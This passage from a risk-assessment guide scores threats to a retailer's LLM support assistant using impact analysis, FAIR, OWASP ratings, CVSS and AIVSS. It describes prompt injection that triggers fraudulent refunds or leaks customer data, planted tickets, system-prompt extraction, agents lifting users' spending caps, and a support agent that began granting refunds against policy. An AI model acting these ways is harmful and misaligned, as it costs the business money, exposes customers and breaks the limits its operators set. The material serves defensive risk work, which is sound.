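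| 5. Data and model poisoning: a planted ticket gives many customers false information | Unmitigated | Any customer can add text to the index | Only tickets that staff have checked enter the index, and a planted test ticket stays out |
| 6. Unbounded consumption: an attacker runs up costs | Partially mitigated | The spending limit caps the bill, but reaching it shuts off the assistant for everyone | A test burst of traffic sets off an alert, and staff block the source in time |
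| 7. Misinformation: a wrong reading of the returns policy triggers a refund | Partially mitigated | The threshold holds large refunds | The eligibility check from row 3 passes tests with ordinary mistaken requests |
| 8. Hidden context exposure: an outsider uses secrets from the prompt | Mitigated | Testers extracted the text and found nothing that gave them access | Someone adds a password, a key or customer data to the prompt |
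| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: the search shows one customer another's ticket | Unmitigated | One index holds everyone's tickets, with no access check | A test with two customer accounts finds no crossing after the retailer adds the check |
| 10. Improper output handling: refund software acts on a false order number | Partially mitigated | The threshold is the only check on the request | The same evidence as for row 3 |

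Row 8 is a good example of rating the scenario. The attack works, because the testers got the model to reveal its prompt, but the prompt didn't give them access to any account or expose any customer. An attacker could still learn from it which tools exist, which makes other attacks easier to plan. Anyone filling in the rows for those attacks should assume that the attacker has read the prompt.

To mitigate the risk in row 2, the retailer has to limit both which addresses the assistant can email and what data it can read. Restricting emails to the address on the customer's account stops the assistant from writing to a stranger, but an attacker who is also a customer could still ask it to send them someone else's order. A tester should try to get an email sent to an outside address, and another customer's order sent to the tester's own account address, before anyone changes the status.

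## How is the business impact of an LLM risk estimated?

Each scenario needs an estimate of its business impact, the harm to the organisation if the scenario happens, as well as a mitigation status. Two scenarios with the same status can have very different impacts. The retailer has mitigated neither the leak of order data nor the planted ticket that misinforms customers, but the leak could lead to action by a regulator, while the planted ticket might only require apologising to a few customers by email.

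### What the business needs the system for

The usual method is business impact analysis. Companies have long used it to plan for outages, by working out how long they could manage without each system. The NIST report *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

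The analysis begins with "what needs to go right". For the support assistant, customers must get correct answers about their own orders, the retailer must pay the refunds it owes and no others, and help must be there when customers ask for it. The assessor then asks what each kind of failure would do:

- Loss of confidentiality: the assistant sends one customer's name, address and purchases to another. The retailer has to investigate, tell the customer and perhaps notify a regulator.
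- Loss of integrity: the assistant pays refunds that the retailer does not owe, or misstates the returns policy.
- Loss of availability: the assistant stops working, and customers wait for staff to answer.

Failures are often partial. For example, the retailer might disable the refund tool to stop a fraud while the chat keeps working. Impact also depends on timing, and Quinn and colleagues recommend assuming the worst case, such as an online shop failing on its busiest day of the year. For the assistant, that might be the week after the holidays, when many customers return gifts.

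This step deliberately leaves out probability. An assessor might otherwise record a smaller impact because an event seems unlikely, and the low likelihood would then count twice when impact and likelihood are combined.

Senior managers should set the criteria for business impact for all systems, because the people who run one system cannot easily judge its importance to the whole company. Quinn and colleagues consider consistency more important than precision, since an estimate can be corrected in later rounds.

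### The kinds of loss

| Kind of loss | Example for the support assistant | Source of a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments | Refunds that the retailer does not owe | Number of refunds × amount |
| Response and recovery | Staff trace the false refunds, and engineers repair the tool | Hours × pay, and quotes from outside investigators |
| Downtime | Staff answer tickets by hand, and some customers give up | Tickets × minutes per ticket × pay |
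| Legal penalties | A fine after a data leak, or an order to compensate a customer | The retailer's lawyers and published decisions |
| Customer harm | A stranger learns where a customer lives | Number of customers, and the worst that could happen to one |
| Lost trust | Customers buy elsewhere | Repeat purchases before and after earlier incidents |
| Model usage bills | Automated messages set off paid model calls | Price per call × number of calls, up to the spending limit |

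NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion guide on enterprise risk management, separates the first effects of an event (primary impact) from those that follow later (secondary impact). If customer data leaks, the primary impact includes the investigation and credit monitoring for the victims. The secondary impact, such as fines and lost market share, may be larger, so an estimate that covers only the first week can miss most of the cost.

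Customer harm needs its own line in the estimate, because a single dollar total would hide harm that costs the retailer little. For example, if the assistant gives a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, the retailer may face a modest bill while the customer is in danger.

A spending limit can also turn one kind of loss, a higher bill, into another, a loss of service. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the retailer normally spends $8,000 a month on model calls and has set its limit at $20,000. An attacker can add at most $12,000 to the bill. But if spending reaches the limit ten days before the end of the month, the assistant is off for those ten days. At 1,000 tickets a day and six minutes per ticket, staff need 100 extra hours a day. At $30 an hour, this costs $30,000 over the ten days, which is more than the attacker could add to the bill.

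### How permissions and detection time bound the loss

An agent's permissions set an upper bound on the direct harm it can do. For payments:

largest direct loss = largest payment × payments per day × days until someone stops them

The approval threshold fixes the first factor at $200. Nothing fixes the second, and the third depends on how soon someone notices.

Suppose an attacker obtains 50 fraudulent refunds a day at $200 each. The retailer loses $10,000 if it catches the fraud after one day and $300,000 if it takes thirty. The refunds go through because of Gap A, the missing checks on the refund request, but Gap B, the missing monitoring, makes the loss thirty times larger by delaying detection.

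Lowering the threshold to $50 would help little, because the same attacker could still take $10,000 a day by requesting 200 refunds. A limit on the daily total works better because it applies however the attacker divides the money. If the payment system released no more than $4,000 a day without approval, thirty days of fraud would cost at most $120,000.

However, honest customers share the same allowance. If an attacker uses it up early in the morning, everyone else has to wait for a member of staff, so the limit prevents some fraud but can cause delays.

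A spending cap limits the possible loss only if the agent cannot change it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine of them lifted spending caps that users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

The possible loss from a data leak is limited instead by the number of customer records the assistant can read, and an attacker may copy many of them in minutes. Catching the leak on the first day helps the retailer warn people, but it cannot undo the copying. In this scenario, limiting each lookup to the current customer's orders reduces the possible loss more than fast detection does.

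### Recording impact on a five-level scale

The simplest way to record impact is to choose a level. Quinn and colleagues cite a US federal standard that defines low, moderate and high impact as limited, serious and severe harm. A loss that the support team considers "serious" may be trivial to the finance director, so each level should correspond to a sum of money or an operational fact. The values below are illustrative, and each company's management would set its own.

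| Level | Money lost in one event | Assistant out of action | Customers whose data reaches a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Under $5,000 | Under an hour | None |
| Low | $5,000 to $50,000 | Up to a day | 1 to 10 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $500,000 | Up to a week | 11 to 1,000 |
| High | $500,000 to $5 million | More than a week, or a day at peak season | 1,001 to 100,000 |
| Very high | Over $5 million | The retailer's whole online shop is down for a day | More than 100,000 |

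The highest level in any column applies. Averaging the columns would let a cheap cleanup cancel out a large leak.

On this scale, the refund fraud is rated low if the retailer catches it after one day and moderate if it catches it after thirty. The rating is one level higher for a loss thirty times as large. Losses of $60,000 and $450,000 would get the same rating.

### Recording impact as a range with a frequency

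The second way keeps the numbers. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method published by the standards body The Open Group, treats risk as a question of how often losses happen and how large they are:

annual loss = loss events per year × loss per event

FAIR also distinguishes attempts from losses, because many attempts fail. In an example from NIST's guide, a hospital estimates a 70% chance that a criminal group will target its records and a 30% chance that such an attack would succeed, so the chance of a loss is 21%. The breach would cost $1.3 million if the attackers destroy the data and $2.5 million if they disclose it. Multiplying these costs by 21% gives an expected loss of $273,000 to $525,000, not counting secondary losses such as lawsuits.

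For the retailer, an event has to mean a campaign, from the first fraudulent refund until someone stops the fraud. If one assessor counted campaigns and another counted single refunds, their frequency estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

The table gives three illustrative values for each input. With the most likely values, one campaign costs 50 × $200 × 30 + $20,000 = $320,000. At one campaign every two years, the annual loss is $160,000. The last two columns show how changing one input at a time affects the annual loss.

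| Input | Low | Most likely | High | Annual loss at low value | Annual loss at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | $64,000 | $320,000 |
| Fraudulent refunds per day | 10 | 50 | 100 | $40,000 | $310,000 |
| Average refund | $100 | $200 | $200 | $85,000 | $160,000 |
| Days until someone stops it | 3 | 30 | 90 | $25,000 | $460,000 |
| Response cost per campaign | $5,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $152,500 | $180,000 |

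Detection time affects the result most, though this depends on the chosen ranges. If the retailer thought three campaigns a year were possible, the annual loss could reach $960,000 and frequency would matter more.

Detection time is still the better place to start, because the retailer can measure it. It can ask who would notice a false refund, and may learn that nobody looks until the accounts team checks the month's payments. It can also plant a harmless test refund and see how long it takes someone to notice. The frequency of successful campaigns is much harder to measure, especially while nobody reviews the tool calls.

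Using the most likely values understates the average loss, because most of the ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. A simple correction is to replace each input with the average of its three values, such as 41 days instead of 30. If the inputs are independent, multiplying these averages gives an expected annual loss of about $223,000, which is 39% higher than the estimate from the most likely values.

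Setting every input to its low value gives a loss of $1,600 a year, and setting every input to its high value gives $1.86 million, but neither is likely. A Monte Carlo simulation finds the likely range between them by drawing a random value for each input, calculating the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times. The simplest version treats the inputs as independent, which is doubtful here. An attacker who takes 100 refunds a day will probably attract attention sooner than one who takes ten, so a simulation that ignores this would exaggerate the worst losses.

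An annual average also doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. If campaigns arrive independently at a rate of one every two years, about 61% of years have none, 30% have one and 9% have two or more. The retailer would usually lose nothing and occasionally lose $320,000 or more, so management should see the loss per event next to the annual figure. NIST notes that some leaders prefer the loss per event and others prefer the annual figure.

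### Which way is enough?

NIST quotes an international standard that bases the choice between a level and a numerical estimate on what decision-makers can use and whether reliable data exist. In practice, a level is enough if every plausible value falls in the same band, or if management would do the same thing anywhere in the range. For example, a leak of the assistant's system prompt can be rated very low without a simulation, because the prompt contains no secrets and the direct cost is a few hours of staff time.

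Estimating a range is worth the effort when management has to compare the loss with the price of a control. For example, if monitoring costs $60,000 a year and cuts detection time from thirty days to one, it saves 29 × $10,000 = $290,000 per campaign. It pays for itself if a campaign would otherwise succeed more than about once every five years. Managers may not know whether the true frequency is 0.3 or 0.8 campaigns a year, but they may well agree that it is above 0.2, which is enough to make the decision.

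### Documented losses

A few cases provide some evidence for the estimates, though the best-documented sum is small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the same answer, did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

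The events date from November 2022, and the decision does not establish that the chatbot used an LLM, but the calculation of damages is still useful. The tribunal awarded the difference between what the customer paid and what they would have paid if the chatbot's answer had been true. A retailer whose assistant misstates the returns policy could estimate its loss per customer in the same way.

The number of customers is harder to estimate. A thousand successful claims of the same size would come to C$650,880 in damages alone. The number depends partly on time, because a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks before the company acknowledges it. Here, the customer first claimed on 17 November, and the airline did not admit to "misleading words" until 8 February.

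Losses can also build up without an attacker. Amla (2026), an executive at the technology services company Kyndryl, describes a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. A customer persuaded it to give a refund and then left a positive public review, and the agent began granting refunds more freely. Digital Today reports a similar account from Suja Viswesan of IBM. Both accounts may describe the same incident, so an assessor should not count them separately. The case is a reason for the retailer to include honest but persistent customers, as well as fraudsters, in its frequency estimate.

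Digital Today also describes a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Again, the loss grew until someone noticed the error.

For downtime, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several outages of Amazon's retail website in March 2026, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. The case helps estimate how long a large online shop can be down, but it is poor evidence of how often AI causes outages.

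Lost trust is the hardest loss to price. Fortune reports that the payments company Klarna replaced human customer service agents with a chatbot, then reversed the decision after complaints about the chatbot's false answers. An assessor could at least estimate the cost of a similar reversal, including hiring and training staff.

### IBM's breach figures

The best-known cost figures come from a yearly study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, sponsored by IBM. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average at $5.89 million for prompt injection and $6.07 million for model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct training data from a model's answers.

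It would be a mistake to copy the $5.89 million average for prompt injection into the retailer's worksheet, because it may be based on few organisations. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of the organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, which is about 126. The two most common types, cloud misconfigurations and compromised connections to other software, accounted for 27% each. If those are shares of the 126, each type affected about 34 organisations, and prompt injection, being no more common, affected at most that many. National samples can be just as small, such as the 34 organisations IBM (2026) reports for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

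The sample is not random either, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. Emerging Europe adds that the researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records, and that the findings favour products that IBM sells. IBM describes the model inversion figure as 18% above the overall average, but its own numbers give 22%.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers organisations that had already suffered a breach, so "one in five" is not the chance that a company with an AI system will have one this year. Even if the report's averages are accurate, they come from breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records and have little bearing on a run of $200 refunds.

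The figures can give an order-of-magnitude estimate for a large leak of order data. Emerging Europe gives an average cost of $192 per record of customers' personal information. If the retailer's assistant exposed the records of 20,000 customers, the cost would be about $3.8 million, or "high" on the scale above. For a leak of one customer's order, the same method gives $192, which is too low because an investigation has fixed costs.

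Time makes less difference in the breach data than in the refund example. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million, or 31% more. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes the difference almost entirely to how quickly organisations found and closed the breach. The data do not prove this, because a large, complicated breach may take longer to contain and also cost more. The modest difference fits the idea that much of the harm from a leak happens early, while fraud costs money every day it continues.

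### When the data are too thin

The retailer has no incident data on refund fraud through its assistant, so a single figure such as "$160,000 a year" would be falsely precise. The retailer should record a range, the source of each input and the date.

The ranges will mostly come from people who know the business. NIST recommends asking several experts for a best case, a most likely case and a worst case, and training them to notice overconfidence. One exercise is to ask them whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies within their range. Comparing their estimates with later outcomes shows which experts' judgment to trust.

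An assessor who copies NIST's method should also recalculate its example first, because the printed range doesn't match the formulas. In the example, an expert estimates that a phishing attack would cost $35,000 at best, $50,000 most likely and $80,000 at worst. A formula that counts the middle value four times gives an average of $52,500. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the worst case minus the best case, divided by six, or $7,500. The range with about 68% confidence should therefore be $45,000 to $60,000, but the guide prints $39,000 to $66,000.

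Multiplying probability by cost can also hide uncertainty if a single probability replaces a range. In another of NIST's examples, an attack has a 50% to 70% chance of happening and would cost $1.7 million to $2.4 million. The guide multiplies the costs by the middle probability, 60%, and gets $1.02 million to $1.44 million. Using both full ranges gives $0.85 million to $1.68 million, which is about twice as wide.

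If nobody can defend even a range, the assessor should write "not estimated" and say why. A blank cell or a zero would drop the loss from every later total. For the refund scenario, the entry might read:

> The estimated loss per campaign ranges from $8,000 to $1.86 million and is most likely $320,000 (moderate, with a worst case of high). In December 2026, the fraud team judged that a campaign would occur between once in five years and once a year, but it had no incident data. The estimate depends most on how long the fraud goes unnoticed (3 to 90 days), which a planted test refund would measure. The estimate excludes lost trust because the retailer has no record of how customers reacted to earlier incidents.

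## How severe is a gap such as missing input validation or unmonitored tool calls?

A severity rating indicates how urgently a gap needs attention. An impact estimate describes only one scenario, but a gap can contribute to several. Gap A, the missing checks on retrieved text and tool arguments, contributes to both the refund fraud and the leak of customer data. The assessor therefore rates each scenario the gap contributes to and gives the gap the highest of those ratings.

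A severity rating made before anyone has tested the gap is preliminary. At that point, the retailer's assessor knows how the assistant works and what it can reach, but nobody has attacked the complete system, and the fraud team's figures are guesses. A preliminary rating is enough to decide what to test and fix first.

Two of the three methods below, the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology and CVSS with its adjustment for AI agents, lean towards the worst case when the facts are uncertain, so their ratings tend to start high and fall as evidence comes in. The third, a likelihood and impact matrix, has no such rule, and its ratings can move either way. A rating may fall because someone fixed the gap or because a test ruled out a suspected problem. Managers need to know which, so the worksheet should give the reason for each change, along with the method, its version, the chosen inputs and the date.

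### A likelihood and impact matrix

The quickest method is to score likelihood and impact separately, here from 1 to 5, and combine the scores. NIST calls the result an exposure rating. OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook* (2025) accompanies a ready-made spreadsheet for prioritising threats quickly.

For impact, the retailer can number its five levels from very low (1) to very high (5). It also needs a scale for likelihood, such as this illustrative one:

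1. Less than once in 20 years
2. Once in 5 to 20 years
3. Once in 1 to 5 years
4. One to ten times a year
5. More than ten times a year

Multiplying the scores gives a number from 1 to 25. The bands in this grid are also illustrative.

| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 medium | 10 high | 15 high | 20 critical | 25 critical |
| 4 | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 high | 16 high | 20 critical |
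| 3 | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 high | 15 high |
| 2 | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 high |
| 1 | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 medium |

The fraud team expects a successful refund campaign every one to five years, which is a likelihood of 3. The most likely loss, $320,000, is a moderate impact, also 3, so the product is 9, or medium. If the data leak is equally likely and the assistant exposes 20,000 customers' records, which is a high impact (4), the product is 12, or high. Gap A contributes to both scenarios, so it is rated high.

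Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rare disaster (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). An organisation that finds this unacceptable can add a rule that any scenario with an impact of 5 is rated at least high.

Each cell also covers a wide range of losses. A score of 3 for both likelihood and impact could mean a $50,000 loss every five years, which averages $10,000 a year, or a $500,000 loss every year. The matrix can therefore help rank the risks in a worksheet, but it can't show whether a control is worth its price.

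### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

Two assessors who disagree about whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 need to know what went into the score before they can usefully discuss it. The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, written for ordinary web applications, breaks a risk rating into 16 factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Eight of these factors concern likelihood. The last column of the table gives their scores for refund fraud through Gap A, assuming that anyone can write to the assistant without logging in and that the application does not log tool calls.

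| Likelihood factor | Options | Refund fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | None 1, some 3, advanced user 5, programming 6, security testing 9 | 3 |
| Motive | Little reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 | 9 |
| Opportunity | Full access or costly resources needed 0, special access 4, some access 7, none 9 | 9 |
| Size of the group | Developers or administrators 2, internal users 4, partners 5, logged-in users 6, anyone online 9 | 9 |
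| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1, difficult 3, easy 7, automated tools 9 | 7 |
| Ease of exploitation | Theoretical 1, difficult 3, easy 5, automated tools 9 | 5 |
| Awareness | Unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public knowledge 9 | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection 1, logs reviewed 3, logs not reviewed 8, no logs 9 | 9 |

The average is 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5. Scores below 3 are low, scores from 3 to just under 6 are medium, and scores of 6 or more are high, so this likelihood is high.

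Four of the other factors measure technical impact, meaning the loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability (whether anyone can trace the attacker). The last four measure business impact, and the retailer uses these because it has business figures. The methodology has no option for "no effect", so the table shows 0 where a factor does not apply.

| Business impact factor | Options | Refund fraud | Data leak |
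|---|---|---|---|
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix 1, minor effect on annual profit 3, significant effect 7, bankruptcy 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation damage | Minimal 1, loss of major accounts 4, loss of goodwill 5, brand damage 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation 2, clear violation 5, high-profile violation 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy violation | One person 3, hundreds 5, thousands 7, millions 9 | 0 | 7 |
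| Average | | 1.5 (low) | 5.0 (medium) |

A final grid combines the two levels:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Refund fraud comes out as medium and the data leak, with the same likelihood, as high. Gap A is again high.

In OWASP's own example, a flaw has a medium likelihood (4.375), a high technical impact (7.25) and a low business impact (2.25). Its severity is therefore high if rated by technical impact and low if rated by business impact. OWASP says to use the business impact if good information about it exists, and the technical impact otherwise. A preliminary rating may have to start with the technical impact and change when someone from the business provides that information.

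Averaging the factors can understate a severe impact. Suppose an exploit would bankrupt the company (9) and the other three business factors have their lowest listed scores. The average is (9 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 3.75, a medium impact. An assessor should look at the largest factor as well as the average. OWASP also allows users to change the weights.

The skill factor is also awkward for prompt injection. More skilled attackers get a higher score, which makes sense if an attack needs skill. But ordinary fraudsters can write a persuasive ticket, and their low skill score lowers the likelihood. OWASP's page opens with a disclaimer about the long debate over this factor and lists more mature methods, including NIST's. Here the skill score doesn't change the likelihood level, since giving the attackers a 9 only raises the average from 7.5 to 8.25.

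*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply this methodology to LLM threats. It lists which of OWASP's risks concern each of three groups: developers who fine-tune models, developers who build on a supplier's model, and end users. The paper leaves the ratings blank in this general matrix but rates two risks for a hypothetical university assistant. It rates prompt injection as high (likelihood 6.75, impact 4.5) and poisoned training data as medium (likelihood 4.25, impact 5.5).

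Both results depend on how Pankajakshan and colleagues changed OWASP's rule: they averaged technical and business impact instead of using business impact alone. The business scores were 6 and 7, both high, so under OWASP's rule prompt injection would be critical and data poisoning high. Their tables are also inconsistent about what prompt injection would disclose, with minimal non-sensitive data in one and extensive critical data in the other. Anyone using these ratings should recalculate them for their own system.

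### CVSS: the technical base score

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor chooses values for a set of metrics that describe the flaw, and a calculator turns them into a score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 dates from 1 November 2023, according to the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

The base metrics describe the flaw itself. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five base metrics for how an attack works and six for its effects. The effects are losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, rated once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems that the attack reaches. Threat metrics cover whether attackers are using the flaw, and environmental metrics cover the particular organisation. If nobody fills in those two groups, the calculation uses their most severe values, according to the *Common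 Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS.

The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. It adds that a score that also includes the threat and environmental groups comes much closer to measuring risk. The NVD supplies calculators but no threat or environmental assessments, so an organisation has to make those assessments itself.

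For refund fraud through Gap A, the base metrics could have these values:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker uses the retailer's website |
| Attack complexity | Low | No safeguard outside the model checks the request |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack works in the normal configuration |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can write to the assistant |
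| User interaction | None | The attacker types directly to the model |
| Effect on the assistant | Low for integrity, otherwise none | It requests refunds it should not request, but the attacker cannot rewrite other records |
| Effect on other systems | Low for integrity, otherwise none | The payment system records and pays false refunds |

CVSS abbreviates these choices in a line called a vector: `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:L/SA:N`. Its base score is 6.9, which is medium.

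Small facts about the system can change this score. If customers had to log in first, the privileges required would be low instead of none, and the base score would fall to 5.3. The score would also be 5.3 if the only attack path were a planted ticket that does nothing until another customer's question brings it up. The direct path exists too, so the higher score applies.

The data leak has a high confidentiality effect on the assistant because the order lookup can return any customer's address. With the same attack metrics and no other effects, its base score is 8.7.

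### AIVSS: adjusting for what an agent can do

A CVSS base score does not reflect how freely an AI agent can act on a flaw. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), whose mitigation levels helped to define the worksheet's statuses, adds an uplift for this. In version 0.8, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the CVSS v4.0 base score. Scores from version 3.1 do not fit, because the metrics differ.
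2. Score ten agent factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, and add them up.
3. Calculate the uplift, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS): AARS = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier.
4. Apply the mitigation factor and round to one decimal place: AIVSS = (CVSS base + AARS) × mitigation factor.

The term 10 − CVSS base is the room left at the top of the scale, and the agent factors decide how much of it the uplift fills. The two multipliers have these values:

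| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Threat multiplier: attackers are using the flaw | 1.00 |
| Threat multiplier: a working demonstration exists (default) | 0.97 |
| Threat multiplier: no known exploit | 0.50 |
| Mitigation factor: none or weak (default) | 1.00 |
| Mitigation factor: partial | 0.83 |
| Mitigation factor: strong | 0.67 |

The default threat multiplier is close to the maximum because, OWASP argues, attacks on agents are often written in plain language that anyone can copy. An assessor should not also enter threat metrics in CVSS, because that would count the same evidence twice.

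Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal and never averaging scores, because a one-point difference does not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

OWASP's first worked case is tool misuse. An attacker types malicious instructions into a public-facing agent that can generate code, and the agent infects the company's internal systems. The base is 9.4, the factor sum 9.0 and the threat multiplier 0.97:

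- AARS = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.5238
- Unmitigated: 9.9238 × 1.00 = 9.9
- Partially mitigated: 9.9238 × 0.83 = 8.2
- Strongly mitigated: 9.9238 × 0.67 = 6.6

OWASP publishes only the unmitigated score for this case. The other two follow from the formula.

The uplift is most useful when the technical flaw looks minor. In another of OWASP's cases, an attacker slowly shifts an assistant's goal over many conversations, and the uplift raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1. When the uplift is larger than the base score, as it is here, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than patching the flaw.

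However, the uplift also narrows the range of scores. The base scores of OWASP's ten cases range from low to critical. After the uplift, and before any mitigation, seven are critical and three are high. A team choosing among ten unmitigated findings therefore gets less help from the AIVSS bands than from the CVSS bands.

### Scoring Gap A

The rubric for the ten factors leads to a sum of 5.0 for the support assistant:

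| Factor | What earns a full point | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 0.5 | It issues small refunds alone, but staff approve large ones |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | It has three tools for fixed purposes |
| Language | Plain language directly drives tool use | 1.0 | A customer's message can lead straight to a refund request |
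| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 | It uses only order records, tickets and help pages |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guards | 0.5 | Its answers vary, but it can only make three kinds of request |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1.0 | The application keeps no log of tool calls |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 1.0 | Its search index keeps old tickets |
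| Identity | Takes on different roles or crosses between customers' accounts | 0.0 | It always uses the same service account |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | Changes its tools or runs code it has written | 0.0 | Its configuration is fixed |

For refund fraud, with a base of 6.9 and the default threat multiplier:

- AARS = (10 − 6.9) × 0.50 × 0.97 = 1.5035
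- Unmitigated: 8.4035 × 1.00 = 8.4 (high)
- Partially mitigated: 8.4035 × 0.83 = 7.0 (high)
- Strongly mitigated: 8.4035 × 0.67 = 5.6 (medium)

The scenario is partially mitigated because the payment system holds refunds above $200, so the score is 7.0. The score before rounding is 6.97, so a half-point change in a single factor could change the band. A factor sum of 4.5 would give 6.9, which is medium.

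Two of the half points are on the low side. The rubric gives autonomy half a point when the agent acts alone only in non-critical or test settings, and it gives non-determinism half a point when strict guardrails are in place, which is hard to claim while Gap A is open. Giving both a full point raises the sum to 6.0 and the three scores to 8.7, 7.2 and 5.8. The bands stay the same, so the rating need not wait for agreement on these two factors.

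An assessor could also lower the score twice for the same $200 limit, first by rating the integrity effect "low" because the limit keeps each refund small, and then by applying the partial mitigation factor. If the integrity effect on the assistant were high instead, the base score would be 8.7 and the partially mitigated score would be 7.7, still in the high band.

The identity factor can give a safer design a higher risk score. The assistant scores 0 on this factor because it always uses one service account, even though that account can read every customer's orders. Running each customer's requests under that customer's limited identity would be safer, but the rubric could add half a point for switching identities and raise the unmitigated score from 8.4 to 8.6. The assessor has to record the safety benefit elsewhere, for example as a smaller confidentiality effect in CVSS.

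The data leak has a base of 8.7 and no mitigation, so it scores 9.3, or critical. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Refund fraud | Data leak | Gap A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact | Medium (9) | High (12) | High |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Medium | High | High |
| AIVSS with current mitigation | High (7.0) | Critical (9.3) | Critical |

All three rate the leak above the fraud, but AIVSS rates each one band higher. Its formula doesn't include what a scenario would cost this retailer. The worksheet should therefore start Gap A at high, based on the business figures, and keep the AIVSS scores as technical evidence. This comparison doesn't show whether different assessors would reach the same scores.

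### No strongly mitigated finding can exceed 6.7

The factor sum is at most 10 and the threat multiplier at most 1, so the uplift can raise the base score to 10 but no higher. Strong mitigation multiplies the total by 0.67, so a strongly mitigated finding can score at most 6.7, in the medium band, however severe the consequences would be if the mitigation failed. A partially mitigated finding can score at most 8.3, so it cannot be critical.

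In one of OWASP's cases, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent at a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water supply. The base score is 6.9, the same as for the retailer's refund fraud, because the attacker needs a privileged position on the local network, while anyone can write to the retailer's support assistant. The factor sum is 7.5, which brings the unmitigated score to 9.2. With strong mitigation, the water plant would score 6.1 and the refund tool 5.6. Both scores are medium, and OWASP says to treat scores in the same band as equal.

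OWASP says it doesn't let the factor fall below 0.67 because no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent that behaves unpredictably. This supports a minimum score, but the factor multiplies the whole total, so it also creates a maximum score, which OWASP doesn't separately justify. OWASP calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

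A strong control makes an accident less likely, but not necessarily less severe. An assessor can show this by recording the unmitigated score and the business impact next to the final score. A manager who reads "Medium (6.1), unmitigated 9.2, very high impact" can see that the water plant's controls need continued testing, while one who reads only "medium" might think the matter can wait.

### Why Gap B resists a score

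Gap B is the lack of review and alerts for tool calls. In AIVSS, it fits most obviously under the opacity factor. If the retailer introduced full logging and traceability, opacity would fall from 1.0 to 0.0 and the factor sum from 5.0 to 4.0. The unmitigated score for refund fraud would then fall by only 0.3 points, from 8.4 to 8.1, even though the control could cut the loss from thirty days of fraud to one day.

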